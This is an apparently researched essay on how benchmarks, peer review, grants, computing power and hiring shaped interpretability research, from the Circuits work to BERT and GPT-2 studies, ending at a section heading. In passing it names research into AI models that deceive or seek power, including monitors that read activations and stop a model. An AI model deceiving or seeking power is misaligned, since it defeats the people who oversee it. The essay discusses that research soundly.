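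Lipton and Steinhardt also describe papers that combine several changes to a model and report a better score without finding out which change was responsible. Researchers usually check this with an ablation study, removing one change at a time. In one case, other researchers re-examined a series of improvements credited to new language model designs and found that the gains had come from better tuning of the training settings. With equal tuning, the LSTM, a type of network that had hardly changed since 1997, got the best results.

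Lipton and Steinhardt suspected several causes, though they acknowledged having no measurements to support them. One was that rapid progress had encouraged an attitude that "strong results excuse weak arguments". Another was that conferences usually review a paper in a single round. A reviewer who rejects a flawed paper with impressive results cannot be sure that anyone will fix the flaw before the next conference, and so may accept it. A further suspected cause was that the field had grown so fast that it was short of experienced reviewers.

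Reviewers rewarded equations and technical novelty as well as scores. Early in Lipton's doctorate, an experienced colleague told him that a paper of his needed more equations, because even equations that are hard to decipher tend to persuade reviewers that a paper is deep. The emphasis on novelty encouraged authors to propose complicated models where a simple one would have done. These preferences could count against careful studies of existing models, which might contain no new method and very little mathematics.

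Lipton and Steinhardt took seriously two arguments against their own advice. The first was that waiting for more tests is perhaps not worth it when a result is as important, and the experiments as expensive, as in the AlexNet paper. That paper combined several techniques without testing them separately, and researchers later found that some were unnecessary. The second was that the people who build new systems need not be the ones who later work out why the systems succeed. Lipton and Steinhardt replied that the missing checks often take only a few extra days, and that many of the papers behind deep learning's success were themselves careful empirical studies.

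Some reviewers have required a record benchmark score before accepting a paper. Birhane and colleagues cite a blog post on peer review in language research by Anna Rogers, who calls this practice "reject-if-not-SOTA" (state of the art). The complaint is common, but it is hard to know how many papers reviewers have rejected for this reason.

Conferences did accept some papers without a record benchmark score. *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks, which produce images or other data by training two networks against each other. The 2014 paper did not claim that its samples were better than those of existing methods, and one reviewer thought it "may not yet be quite strong enough for NIPS". The conference accepted it anyway, and it became one of the most cited papers in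 machine learning. Lotfi and colleagues use the story to show what benchmark-minded reviewing can miss, though in this case the reviewing worked.

### Interpretability at the language conferences

ACL and EMNLP are the two leading conferences on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Both sort papers by subject into tracks, and since 2020 they have had a track for interpretability and analysis, which covers research on how models work. According to *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024), the number of papers in this track rose from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023. This 78% growth was the fastest of the tracks compared.

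The category is broader than the study of internals. It includes any paper that aims at a deeper understanding of how language systems behave or how they work inside, so it covers studies of a model's mistakes as well as studies of its attention heads. A new track may also attract papers that researchers would once have submitted under another heading. The figures show that work aimed at understanding was growing quickly at these conferences, but not how much of it examined weights and activations.

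Mosbach and colleagues then asked whether anyone outside the track used this work. They built a network of 185,384 publications from every ACL and EMNLP paper from 2018 to 2023, the papers these cited, and the papers that cited them. They used a classifier to predict the subject of papers from other venues based on title and abstract. On two test sets, it correctly determined whether a paper belonged to interpretability and analysis 78% and 88% of the time.

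Average citation counts would have been misleading, since a few famous papers collect most of the citations. The researchers used a measure called the citation success index instead. For two tracks $A$ and $B$ in the same year, it is

$$\mathrm{CSI}(A, B) = P(c_a > c_b)$$

where $c_a$ and $c_b$ are the citation counts of a paper drawn at random from each track. A value above 50% favours $A$. For interpretability against machine translation in 2023 it was 57.1%. Only two tracks, ethics and large language models, came out ahead of interpretability that year.

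Most citations to interpretability papers came from outside the subfield, as was normal for other tracks. But interpretability papers were unusually central. The researchers measured how often a paper lies on the shortest chain of citations between two others, and the typical interpretability paper scored higher than the typical paper in every other track except large language models.

In the spring of 2024 the team also surveyed 138 people who worked on NLP, 61% of whom did not do interpretability research themselves. Among those who did not, 60% said interpretability research had given them research ideas, and 65% said it had changed how they thought about what models can and cannot do. Only nine of the 138 said it had no effect on their work. Most thought progress in the previous five years would have been slower without it, but not impossible.

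People who worked on interpretability rated its effect on progress lower than outsiders did. Mosbach and colleagues suggest that specialists may judge the field by its average paper, while outsiders may have read only the best-known ones. It's also possible that specialists are better informed.

Respondents thought interpretability mattered much less for building large models than for some other work. Asked about five areas, 72% called it very important for research on bias and 63% for research on reasoning. For engineering large language models, the most common answer was "somewhat important", at 47%, and 31% said it was not important. A close reading of 556 papers showed a similar pattern. Many new methods drew heavily on interpretability findings, but the most influential papers from outside the subfield cited such findings without being driven by them. Advances in architecture and pre-training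 (the first and largest stage of a language model's training) appeared less often among the papers that interpretability had strongly influenced.

Respondents chose to take part, and the researchers advertised the survey partly through their own networks. This probably inflated the share who called interpretability work important, which was 133 of 138. The 31% is more striking because it came from a group that mostly favoured the field.

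By the early 2020s, a language researcher who studied how models work could publish at a leading conference and expect to be read, so it is hard to say such work was neglected. This doesn't contradict the findings about NeurIPS and ICML, since Birhane's sample ends in 2019 and the ACL track opened a year later, at a conference with a different community. But the researcher could not expect the people who trained the largest models to do anything differently because of the research.

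### Two communities with separate venues

Language researchers had been studying what neural networks learn about grammar since at least 2016. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many of them had struggled to find an audience. The first BlackboxNLP workshop, held in 2018 for such research, immediately became one of the most popular workshops at any ACL conference. The main conference opened its interpretability track two years later.

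Benchmarks contributed to this success by creating an audience for the study of internals. Transformers were rapidly rising to the top of the rankings on standard language tasks, and people wanted to know how they did it.

A second community came from computer vision, which was then at the centre of machine learning. Saphra found that over three times as many ICML papers in 2020 referred to the main vision conference as to any of the ACL conferences. Interpretability in vision mostly meant saliency maps, and researchers were growing sceptical of them. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his group's study of circuits from work on saliency maps.

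From March 2020 to April 2021, Olah's group published a series of articles called the Circuits thread in *Distill*, an online journal known for interactive diagrams. *Distill* went on hiatus in July 2021. By then several of the researchers had moved to Anthropic, where they turned from image models to language models and started a new series, the Transformer Circuits thread. The paper on induction heads appeared in that series in 2022.

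The circuits approach had been a departure from earlier work in vision, but in language research it continued what people were already doing. Most of the newcomers didn't know this. Many came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. They were often drawn by the argument that language models might threaten humanity's survival and that understanding the models better would reduce the danger. Grants from charities with similar concerns helped their community grow.

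Until the middle of 2023, researchers doing mechanistic work shared most of their findings on blogs, on forums such as *LessWrong* and the *AI Alignment Forum*, in chat groups, or at invitation-only workshops. Some people in the community opposed publication altogether because they feared it would help others build more powerful AI. Researchers never submitted a good deal of mechanistic work to conferences, which complicates any attempt to infer conferences' attitudes from their programmes.

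When the newcomers began publishing at conferences, language researchers complained publicly that they were ignoring earlier work. Jacob Andreas joked that it was once again the "time of the year when we reinvent probing". Yonatan Belinkov, a co-founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote in 2023 that a paper on reading and controlling models' internal representations had not engaged with about five years of research, including direct precedents.

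Saphra and Wiegreffe note that a popular guide to mechanistic interpretability credited activation patching, which swaps activations between inputs, to a 2022 paper, although two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. The guide classed the technique as mechanistic, but not the 2022 paper that used it. They add that NLP researchers had been interested in sparse encodings of language, the idea behind sparse autoencoders, since at least 2018.

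Language researchers came to distrust probes partly because, in badly designed experiments, a probe could seem to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. They responded with better baselines and causal experiments, and researchers later called for the same kind of test on sparse autoencoders.

The two researchers who wrote this history had published in the older NLP tradition, and much of their evidence of friction comes from social media posts. They do not put all the blame on one side. Many language researchers did not know that a community was growing on the forums, and the newcomers may have taken their absence as a lack of interest. Some of the newer work was also more than rediscovery. The work on induction heads explained how two heads work together, while earlier studies had mostly described heads one at a time.

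The word "mechanistic" acquired four meanings along the way:

- research that finds the causal steps leading from a network's input to its output, by studying the representations in between;
- any research that describes a model's internals, such as its weights or activations;
- any research by members of the mechanistic interpretability community;
- any interpretability research at all, especially on language models.

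These different meanings of "mechanistic" make it hard to count papers. A 2017 study that trained probes on a translation model counts if the word covers all work on activations, but not if it requires causal evidence. A forum post from 2022 might count only because of who wrote it. Language researchers have increasingly adopted the label for their own work, partly because students and funders look for it. A rise in the number of "mechanistic" papers after 2023 could therefore include research that would have existed anyway under another name.

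### Publishing outside peer review

Researchers who posted on the forums and company websites did not have to beat a benchmark or add equations to look serious, demands that Lipton and Steinhardt had criticised. They could report a partial result on a toy model within days, and people with no academic position could take part.

Some of this work was very influential. After Anthropic published promising results with sparse autoencoders in 2023, in its own series rather than at a conference, other researchers quickly took up the method. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite eleven follow-up works from 2024 alone.

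The harm was mostly duplicated effort. A reviewer from the ACL community would probably have recognised activation patching and asked for the earlier references or a comparison with an established baseline. Without such reviewers, gaps in the reading lists persisted. Popular tutorials on mechanistic interpretability often begin their account of language models in 2021 or 2022, so a newcomer who relies on them may never learn about the earlier work on probes or attention.

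Peer review doesn't always prevent this sort of mistake. Belinkov's complaint concerned a research paper rather than a forum post, and the untested explanation of batch normalization had appeared at ICML. Review helps when the reviewers know the relevant literature, but in a fast-growing field split between two communities, many of them would have known only half of it. Researchers doing the early work on circuits probably gained more from the freedom to publish unusual material than they lost by going without reviews. Missing review mattered more once the newcomers turned to language models, where a large body of similar work already existed.

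The two communities have since moved closer. In 2023 BlackboxNLP invited mechanistic researchers to join a panel on the divide. ICML hosted a workshop on mechanistic interpretability in 2024, and such meetings now often include speakers from the older NLP community. The workshop's organisers described its subject as reverse engineering, or working out the algorithms inside a network from its weights and activations. Mechanistic researchers had favoured this comparison since 2021, when Anthropic's researchers likened their work to recovering a program's source code from its compiled form.

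Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic interpretability researcher, conceded at the 2023 panel that the newcomers still preferred general machine-learning conferences, or their own workshops, to specialised NLP venues. ACL's rules on preprints (papers posted online before review) had been one deterrent, and ACL relaxed them in 2024.

### Requests to reward ideas over scores

In 2018 Lipton and Steinhardt asked machine-learning conferences to make room for critical writing about the field. ICML has since done so with position papers, which argue for a view instead of presenting a new method. At least two in its 2026 proceedings object to how the field judges research.

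In *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) argues that in most current work, researchers either raise benchmark scores without learning why their systems work or prove theorems about simplified models that may tell them little about real ones. He also argues that reviewers take large models and elaborate theory as signs of depth, which he calls a "complexity premium". This puts small research groups at a disadvantage, because a simple experiment that isolates one mechanism can look trivial beside a huge system.

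He proposes that researchers begin with an idea about how a system works, derive from it a "signature" that should be visible in modern models, and design an experiment to look for that signature. One of his examples is mixup, a training method that blends pairs of examples,

$$x_\lambda = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)\,x_j$$

and blends their labels in the same proportion. The idea is that this makes a network behave almost linearly between examples. If that is right, the network's output should change at a fairly steady rate as $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1, and researchers can check this in a large model by measuring the output along the way. The result is informative even if the model is nowhere near the top of a leaderboard. The work on induction heads had much the same form, since the copying rule predicted particular mistakes.

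He advises reviewers to judge whether a claim is clear, whether it identifies a mechanism and whether evidence could contradict it. He says they should not reject a paper mainly because it lacks a state-of-the-art result, or demand large-scale experiments when its main contribution is conceptual. This would help much interpretability research, which usually doesn't change a model's score.

Diaz-Rodriguez supports his proposal with three well-known pieces of research that already followed this pattern, which he says underlies much of the field's most insightful work. These examples show that such research could succeed under the existing rules, but not how many similar papers reviewers rejected, or how many nobody wrote because a larger model seemed less risky.

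Lotfi and colleagues make a broader argument based on exaptation, the term in evolutionary biology for the reuse of a trait for something other than its original function. For example, bones from the jaw joint became part of the mammalian middle ear. Ideas can be reused in the same way, but only if somebody preserves them until they are needed. If a field has one main test of merit, ideas that do badly on it may disappear too early, a loss they call an "exaptation tax".

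Their best example concerns conferences. The attention mechanism, on which transformers depend, came out of work on machine translation, where machine learning and computational linguistics overlap. Computational linguistics had kept its own venues and standards for decades. Transformers later supplied part of the design of the protein model AlphaFold 2. No one planning a project on proteins would have thought to fund a conference on translation.

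The example only partly supports the case against benchmarks. Translation research relied on them heavily, and Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks delayed neural translation but eventually confirmed that it was better. All their historical cases also involve ideas that survived. If benchmarks led researchers to abandon other ideas, those ideas have been forgotten, which makes the harm very hard to estimate.

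Their remedies include using several kinds of evaluation side by side and creating protected venues for work that cannot be compared by score. Interpretability has already had something like these venues. BlackboxNLP gave language researchers an audience when they had trouble finding one elsewhere, and the forums let people without record benchmark scores develop the study of circuits for years. But the forums also kept those people away from the researchers who knew the most about their subject. A protected venue would work better if its organisers had outsiders review some of the papers.

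## Funding, computing power and jobs

The people who developed the study of circuits on forums and company websites didn't need a conference's approval, but they still needed salaries and computers. Funders and employers influence what researchers study by funding some topics and not others, by deciding who can use powerful computers and look inside the best models, and by hiring people with particular skills. Their effect on research into models' internals was mixed and depended a good deal on who was paying. If they had cared only about scores, they would have drawn researchers away from it.

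### DARPA's programme on explanation

DARPA did much to spread benchmarking in the 1980s, and thirty years later it became a major funder of work on explaining AI. It planned its Explainable Artificial Intelligence programme, or XAI, in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. The programme aimed to help users understand AI systems, manage them and trust them to the right degree. One intended user was an intelligence analyst who needs to know why a program that sifts large amounts of data has made particular recommendations.

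DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a web page from 2016, describes two test problems, one in classification for intelligence analysis and one in reinforcement learning for autonomous systems. DARPA planned to test prototypes throughout the programme and to finish with a software library that others could adapt for military or commercial use. The programme produced a public toolkit. Its researchers found that users preferred systems that explained their decisions, and that explanations helped most when the system was wrong.

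A large government funder was paying for explanations years before chatbots made the public worry about AI. But XAI mainly aimed to help users, and an explanation can do that without correctly describing what happens inside the network. David Bau and colleagues at MIT did use some of the money to study internals, matching individual units of image-generating networks to objects such as trees and doors.

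### What safety donors paid for

Charities concerned about dangerous AI had a more direct reason to care about mechanisms. The largest, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In its 2021 *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, Open Philanthropy named interpretability as one of its directions. It asked for work on the "mechanistic understanding" of neural networks, which it hoped would reveal kinds of failure that nobody had anticipated.

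Open Philanthropy's grants solely for interpretability were often small. It gave Neel Nanda $70,000 for independent research and Northeastern University, where Bau had become a professor, $562,128 over two years for his work on language models. Open Philanthropy's *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group Interpretability Work* records another $737,000 over two years for a group led by Atticus Geiger, to cover research, free course materials and a mentoring scheme. These three grants, which are only examples, come to about $1.4 million. Sums like these can pay a few salaries but can't fund a large laboratory.

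By 2024 the same donor was spending much more on tests. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* found $28 million of technical AI safety grants for that year in the grants database, 68% of it for evaluations and benchmarking. That left about $9 million for everything else, including interpretability, robustness, forecasting and training new researchers. The count took a few hours, relied mostly on the names of the grants, and comes with a warning about errors. But Open Philanthropy's own *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* supports the general picture, reporting roughly $25 million spent on better benchmarks for the capabilities of AI agents.

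The donor wanted these benchmarks to give early warning of dangerous abilities, a different purpose from ImageNet's, and the US and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of the results. Still, in 2024 the biggest safety donor seems to have put more money into measuring what models can do than into finding out how they do it, which doesn't fit a simple account in which companies want scores and safety donors want understanding.

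Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months, in grants that would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. It listed 21 research areas in five groups. The group with the most areas, seven, was "model transparency", which included monitoring activations, finding the features that a model represents, and building benchmarks for interpretability methods.

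The donor also marked eight areas as favourites. Only one, the use of internal methods on realistic tasks, was in the transparency group. The donor's stated reason for including it was that practical applications had been limited so far and interpretability had seldom done better than methods that use only inputs and outputs. Another favourite, in a different group, was the use of activations to estimate how often a model will misbehave in very rare ways. The donor set a high bar for proposals to design more transparent kinds of language model, and advised applicants who were considering several topics to avoid that one. The call therefore encouraged researchers to study the kind of model that companies were already building.

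In the same document, Open Philanthropy asked for alternatives to sparse autoencoders for finding features, although it described sparse autoencoders as the most widely studied approach. It was trying to draw researchers away from a method they had taken up in large numbers without prompting from any grant programme.

### Other grants

In December 2023 OpenAI offered $10 million to outside researchers for work on controlling AI systems more capable than people, a problem it called superalignment. Interpretability was one of the topics. Universities, nonprofits and individuals could apply for grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Five months later OpenAI disbanded its own Superalignment team, so the grants are better evidence of its interest at the time than of a lasting commitment.

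In 2024 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, announced £8.5 million for research on protecting society from the wider effects of AI, a subject that has little to do with models' internals. Its Alignment Project, which began in 2025 with £15 million, lists interpretability among its topics.

Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, went further with a call for interpretability alone. Its *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* offered between $300,000 and $1 million per project for new ways to detect and reduce deceptive behaviour in AI models. Even the smallest grant would be more than four times the size of Nanda's. A second call, *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*, offered up to $1 million in one tier and $1 million to $5 million or more in another. It covered research on understanding,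 predicting and controlling the risks of the most advanced systems, so interpretability proposals would compete with other approaches.

In August 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab began offering grants of up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for training models further (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). The suggested topics include the mechanisms by which training on a narrow harmful task can make a model misbehave much more broadly, but most concern behaviour after training or resistance to tampering.

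A few grants support individual students. UVA School of Data Science's *As AI Agents Advance, New Fellowship Backs UVA Safety Research* (2026) reports that the company Mace AI funds a doctoral fellowship at the University of Virginia covering interpretability, explainability and safety more generally.

### The growth of 2026

Funding for AI safety as a whole has grown quickly. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training people for the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. These figures include no separate sum for interpretability.

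*AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) has compiled estimates for the main charitable donors. The largest, along with Schmidt Sciences, are:

| Donor | Given to AI safety in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
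| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |

The *Bulletin*'s figure of $400 million for Coefficient Giving is higher than the organization's own figure because it includes all public grants from two of the organization's funds, rather than only those for technical work and related training. Several of the 2026 figures are rough projections. For Longview, the *Bulletin* doubled the figure for the first half of the year.

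The *Bulletin*'s figures for all donors, including those too small for this table, add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, with a little double counting where one donor gives through another. Coefficient Giving accounts for nearly three quarters of the first total and more than half of the second. Koch and Peterson worried about a field that depends on a handful of organisations, and safety research outside the companies depends heavily on this one donor. A change in its priorities therefore matters more than it would if the money came from ten equally large donors with different priorities.

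Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. Resolution researches alignment (making AI systems act as people intend). It has also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which is known for studying how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy. Another $68 million over three years is for Epoch AI, partly to expand its work on benchmarks. These grants can't be counted as funding for interpretability, though some of the researchers may use interpretability methods.

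*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announced that FAR.AI, a smaller safety laboratory, had also received funding commitments during 2025 from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and several others.

### Safety money and industry money

Stanford University's AI Index put corporate investment in AI at about $252 billion in 2024, about 1,500 times the $168 million that Coefficient Giving committed that year.

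The ratio is a poor measure of how much the world spends on raising scores compared with understanding models. Corporate investment includes takeovers, and stakes in companies that use AI without doing any research on it. Coefficient Giving's figure covers much more than interpretability, but leaves out governments and all other donors. The companies' own interpretability teams are also counted on the industry side, even though they study internals. A sound comparison would set the cost of interpretability research against that of capability research, but AI companies don't usually publish either. The two costs also need not be equal, since a researcher can analyse a finished model without paying to train another.

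Counting papers avoids some of these problems. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research* found that safety research was growing fast but was still "a drop in the bucket" of AI research. This count also covers all safety research, not just work on model internals, and it misses research posted on forums.

Charity and industry money also come partly from the same source. The OpenAI Foundation, which expects to be one of the largest donors, is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) linked the next wave of donations, which could reach $40 billion a year, to the stock-market listings of two AI companies. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, also have much of their wealth invested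 in AI. When he asked several people who know the field how likely the leading AI companies were to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years, one said their instinct was "not that low".

So money made from scaling funds a growing share of the research meant to check its results, and a crash would hurt both the companies and that research. This might make donors reluctant to support work that threatens the companies, but there is little evidence of that. The *Bulletin* lists speed limits on AI, liability laws and off-switches among Tallinn's priorities, and none of these would obviously raise the value of AI shares.

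### Whether funders disfavoured understanding

Some funders supported research on understanding AI models. DARPA funded work on explaining AI systems from 2017, the largest AI safety donor asked for mechanistic research in 2021, and Schmidt Sciences now has a programme devoted solely to such work. In 2022, a researcher who wanted to study circuits could reasonably seek support from safety donors without promising a record benchmark score.

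Donors offered small sums for interpretability when the field was young, and the largest of them later gave more to evaluations. Funders also tended to want particular kinds of results. DARPA wanted explanations that users could act on, while the safety donors wanted ways to catch deception and other misbehaviour. A researcher who was simply curious about how a network represents grammar had a weaker case for funding from either.

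It is hard to know how much the grants influenced research. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* assembled 323 documented events from 2005 to June 2026 and found that money and research attention rarely coincide, and that one tends to follow the other by years. When money comes second, a grant programme reflects what researchers had already made attractive. For instance, the Circuits articles began the year before Open Philanthropy's call for mechanistic work.

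### Computing power and the largest models

Grants are less useful to researchers who cannot access the models worth studying. In a 2023 article in *Science*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported that companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. They also found that the share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one company author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. The share was even higher among the recent, highly cited papers that Birhane's group examined.

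The AI Index has more recent figures for a different group of models, those its compilers consider notable, whatever their size. Industry produced nearly 90% of these in 2024, up from 60% in 2023. Universities built few of them, but could still study them and propose ideas that others used, and they remained the leading source of highly cited research.

Koch and Peterson write that large technology companies are replacing government as the main outside influence on AI research, and they expect academics to rely increasingly on industry for the models they use. Interpretability researchers need only a copy of a model's weights and enough computing power to run it, whereas improving a model requires the means to train it. Without the weights, most interpretability methods are impossible.

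Some companies publish the weights of their models. Anyone with suitable hardware can download such an open-weight model, record its activations, switch off an attention head or add a steering direction. A closed model's weights stay on the company's computers. Customers send text and receive text back, sometimes with the probabilities of a few tokens, but they cannot see the activations.

A grant cannot buy access to a closed model's internals unless the company that owns the model agrees. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals offered to pay for online access to the most advanced models. With that access, a researcher can test a closed model's behaviour thousands of times but cannot train a probe on its activations. The most direct work on the internals of the strongest closed models therefore takes place at the companies that sell them, or on terms that those companies set.

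Companies have commercial reasons to keep their weights secret, since a competitor could use them immediately. They also have a safety reason because, as Thinking Machines Lab acknowledges, safeguards built into a model may not survive further training by someone else. Publishing weights helps outsiders look for hidden faults, but it also helps anyone who wants to remove the model's refusals. People who put safety first can therefore disagree about whether outsiders should have the weights.

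### The cost of reading an open model

An open model may still be too large for a university group. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes per parameter, takes up 140 gigabytes. A widely used data-centre chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a group needs at least two of them just to load the model.

Recording activations takes much more space. Suppose that the model has 80 layers and represents each token in each layer by 8,192 numbers, as some open models of this size do. Storing one list of numbers per layer takes

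$$80 \times 8{,}192 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 1.3 \text{ megabytes per token}$$

The activations for a million tokens, roughly the length of several long novels, would fill 1.3 terabytes. Researchers can save space by recording a single layer or by discarding activations as soon as they have used them. A probe may need only a few thousand examples, but a sparse autoencoder usually learns from billions of tokens, which is one reason the method favours organisations with a lot of computing power.

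Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders released in 2024, shows how many computing resources interpretability research can require. Making it took about 15% as much computing power as training the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, one of the models it covers, and about 20 petabytes of storage for activations. Few universities could have done this. Because the company released the results for free, outsiders could study millions of features without repeating the work. Academic interpretability researchers can therefore benefit from industry's greater computing power, but the company chooses which models and methods to support.

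The US National Science Foundation has funded a different solution, awarding $9 million for the National Deep Inference Fabric, which Bau leads at Northeastern. The award is about 16 times the size of Open Philanthropy's two-year grant for Bau's own research, which seems reasonable for equipment that serves a whole field. The service loads large open models onto shared computers. A researcher writes a short program specifying which activations to read or change and sends it over the internet. The service runs the model with those changes and returns the requested values. Many people can use one loaded copy, so researchers can afford to study large open models without owning the chips. The service does not give them access to the internals of closed models.

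Donors have also begun to treat computing power as a normal research cost. Coefficient Giving says it encourages the groups it supports to consider larger computing budgets and higher salaries.

### Jobs in industry and elsewhere

Higher salaries are necessary because the companies that own the strongest models also compete for the people who could study them. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that the share of new AI PhDs in North America who went into industry rose from about 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020. Most presumably left for work unrelated to interpretability, but universities also lost people who might have supervised the next group of students.

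Nanda's career shows how a charity can help support a researcher who later shapes a company team's work. He left Anthropic, became an independent researcher with $70,000 from Open Philanthropy, and went on to lead the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes that team's shift in strategy towards more immediately useful work.

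Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all employed people to study models' internals, but they don't regularly publish how many, or what share of their research staff these people make up. Author lists are a poor substitute because they can include outside collaborators and people from other teams, so any percentage for the three companies would be a guess.

Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on this approach, which applies simple tools such as probes and steering to particular safety problems. The estimate covers only one kind of interpretability, and its boundaries are loose, since the names listed include the philosopher David Chalmers and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Even if the true number were several times higher, the group would be very small compared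 with the AI industry.

Job advertisements reflect how new interpretability is as a specialism. When advertising research posts in the field, Anthropic has asked for a strong record of research in any subject and some earlier work on interpretability, rather than a particular degree. This makes the jobs accessible to a physicist or neuroscientist who has published a small interpretability project online. Even without a record benchmark score, such an applicant could be a stronger candidate than someone who had spent several years making small improvements to leaderboard results.

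Investors have also started to fund interpretability. Goodfire, a start-up that builds tools for examining and changing models' internals, raised $50 million in April 2025 from investors including Anthropic, and $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. The second sum is more than 100 times the total of the three Open Philanthropy grants to Nanda, Northeastern and Geiger's group. Investors expect a return, so they are betting that customers will pay for better control over models. The funding is little evidence of whether anyone will pay for an explanation that has no immediate use.

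### Training programmes

Many people now enter the field through short fellowships in which an experienced mentor supervises a research project. One of the best known is MATS, which began as the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support* (2024) records two grants to MATS totalling $2,381,609, for talks, workshops and mentoring in alignment, interpretability and governance. In the summer of 2024, MATS participants spent ten weeks in Berkeley on projects in areas including mechanistic interpretability, evaluations and AI governance. One of these participants co-founded Decode Research, which builds interpretability tools.

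A fellowship can influence the field long after it ends, because someone who spends ten weeks learning to find circuits has an advantage when applying for the next job that requires that skill. In December 2026, Garg used this idea in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* to study which research directions the field is backing. He collected the public lists of projects and mentors from MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp, labelled each entry with research themes, and analysed the themes across the four programmes.

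Project lists give an earlier sign of where research is heading than papers do, because they show what mentors want new researchers to learn now, while papers reflect decisions made a year or two before. But the lists show only which projects are on offer, not how many people complete them or find work afterwards. The method also gives a mentor with one place the same weight as a mentor with five unless the analyst corrects for the difference.

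Overlapping themes also make projects difficult to count by field. SPAR (2026) listed 137 projects for the spring. One, from the University of California, Berkeley, is a proposal to find patterns in a model's activations that signal deception or power-seeking, and to stop the model before it acts. SPAR labels it as alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability, so a count by theme would include it three times, although the programme is training people for only one project. The project studies internals in order to prevent misbehaviour, so a rise in the count for mechanistic interpretability need not mean that more people are trying to explain whole models.

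These programmes mostly prepare people for research. *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* argues that almost all entry programmes in AI safety are for researchers, even though people in the field widely agree that research is not its most neglected career. Coefficient Giving now reports that AI safety has more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own main limit is staff time. By late 2026, the shortage was increasingly one of people, at least for the kinds of research that safety donors want.

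## Which models, questions and methods were studied

At first, leaderboards influenced which networks researchers examined and what they asked about them. Later choices depended at least as much on which networks researchers could download and what others had already found out about them.

### From image classifiers to BERT and GPT-2

The Circuits articles, which began in 2020, examined InceptionV1, a Google image classifier whose design had won the ImageNet competition in 2014. Language researchers moved from LSTMs to the transformers that were topping benchmark rankings, especially BERT, which Google released in 2018 for anyone to download. BERT fills in missing words using the text on both sides.

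In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 articles on the syntactic abilities of transformers. BERT accounted for 30% of the 3,074 results they recorded, and BERT and its variants together for 58%. They think researchers concentrated on BERT because it was available early, performed well and suited many questions, so high scores would be only one of the reasons. Their count covers only research on syntax, and no equally careful count seems to exist for interpretability as a whole.

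Researchers kept studying BERT long after other models had overtaken it on benchmarks. Many papers had already described its layers, so newcomers could compare their results with earlier findings, a benefit that didn't depend on BERT's ranking. In recent years, most syntax studies have used models that predict the next token, as chatbots do.

GPT-2 small, a standard model in circuit research, is the smallest version of a model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has about 124 million parameters. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka list eleven milestones in mechanistic interpretability from 2020 to 2023. Three used a version of GPT-2, and four used toy models or small transformers, including one that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Researchers would not have picked the models in those four for their leaderboard rank.

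Pythia is another exception. The nonprofit EleutherAI released this family of models in 2023 so that researchers could study how language models develop. Unlike a single high-scoring finished model, the family includes saved copies from many stages of training and several versions of the smaller models that differ only in their random seed.

Shared software also made some models easier to study than others. TransformerLens, a free library, lets researchers record and change the activations of the models it supports. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeated an earlier study of GPT-2 small and Pythia and extended it to Llama 3.1 8B, using TransformerLens for all three models.

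### The distance from the models people use

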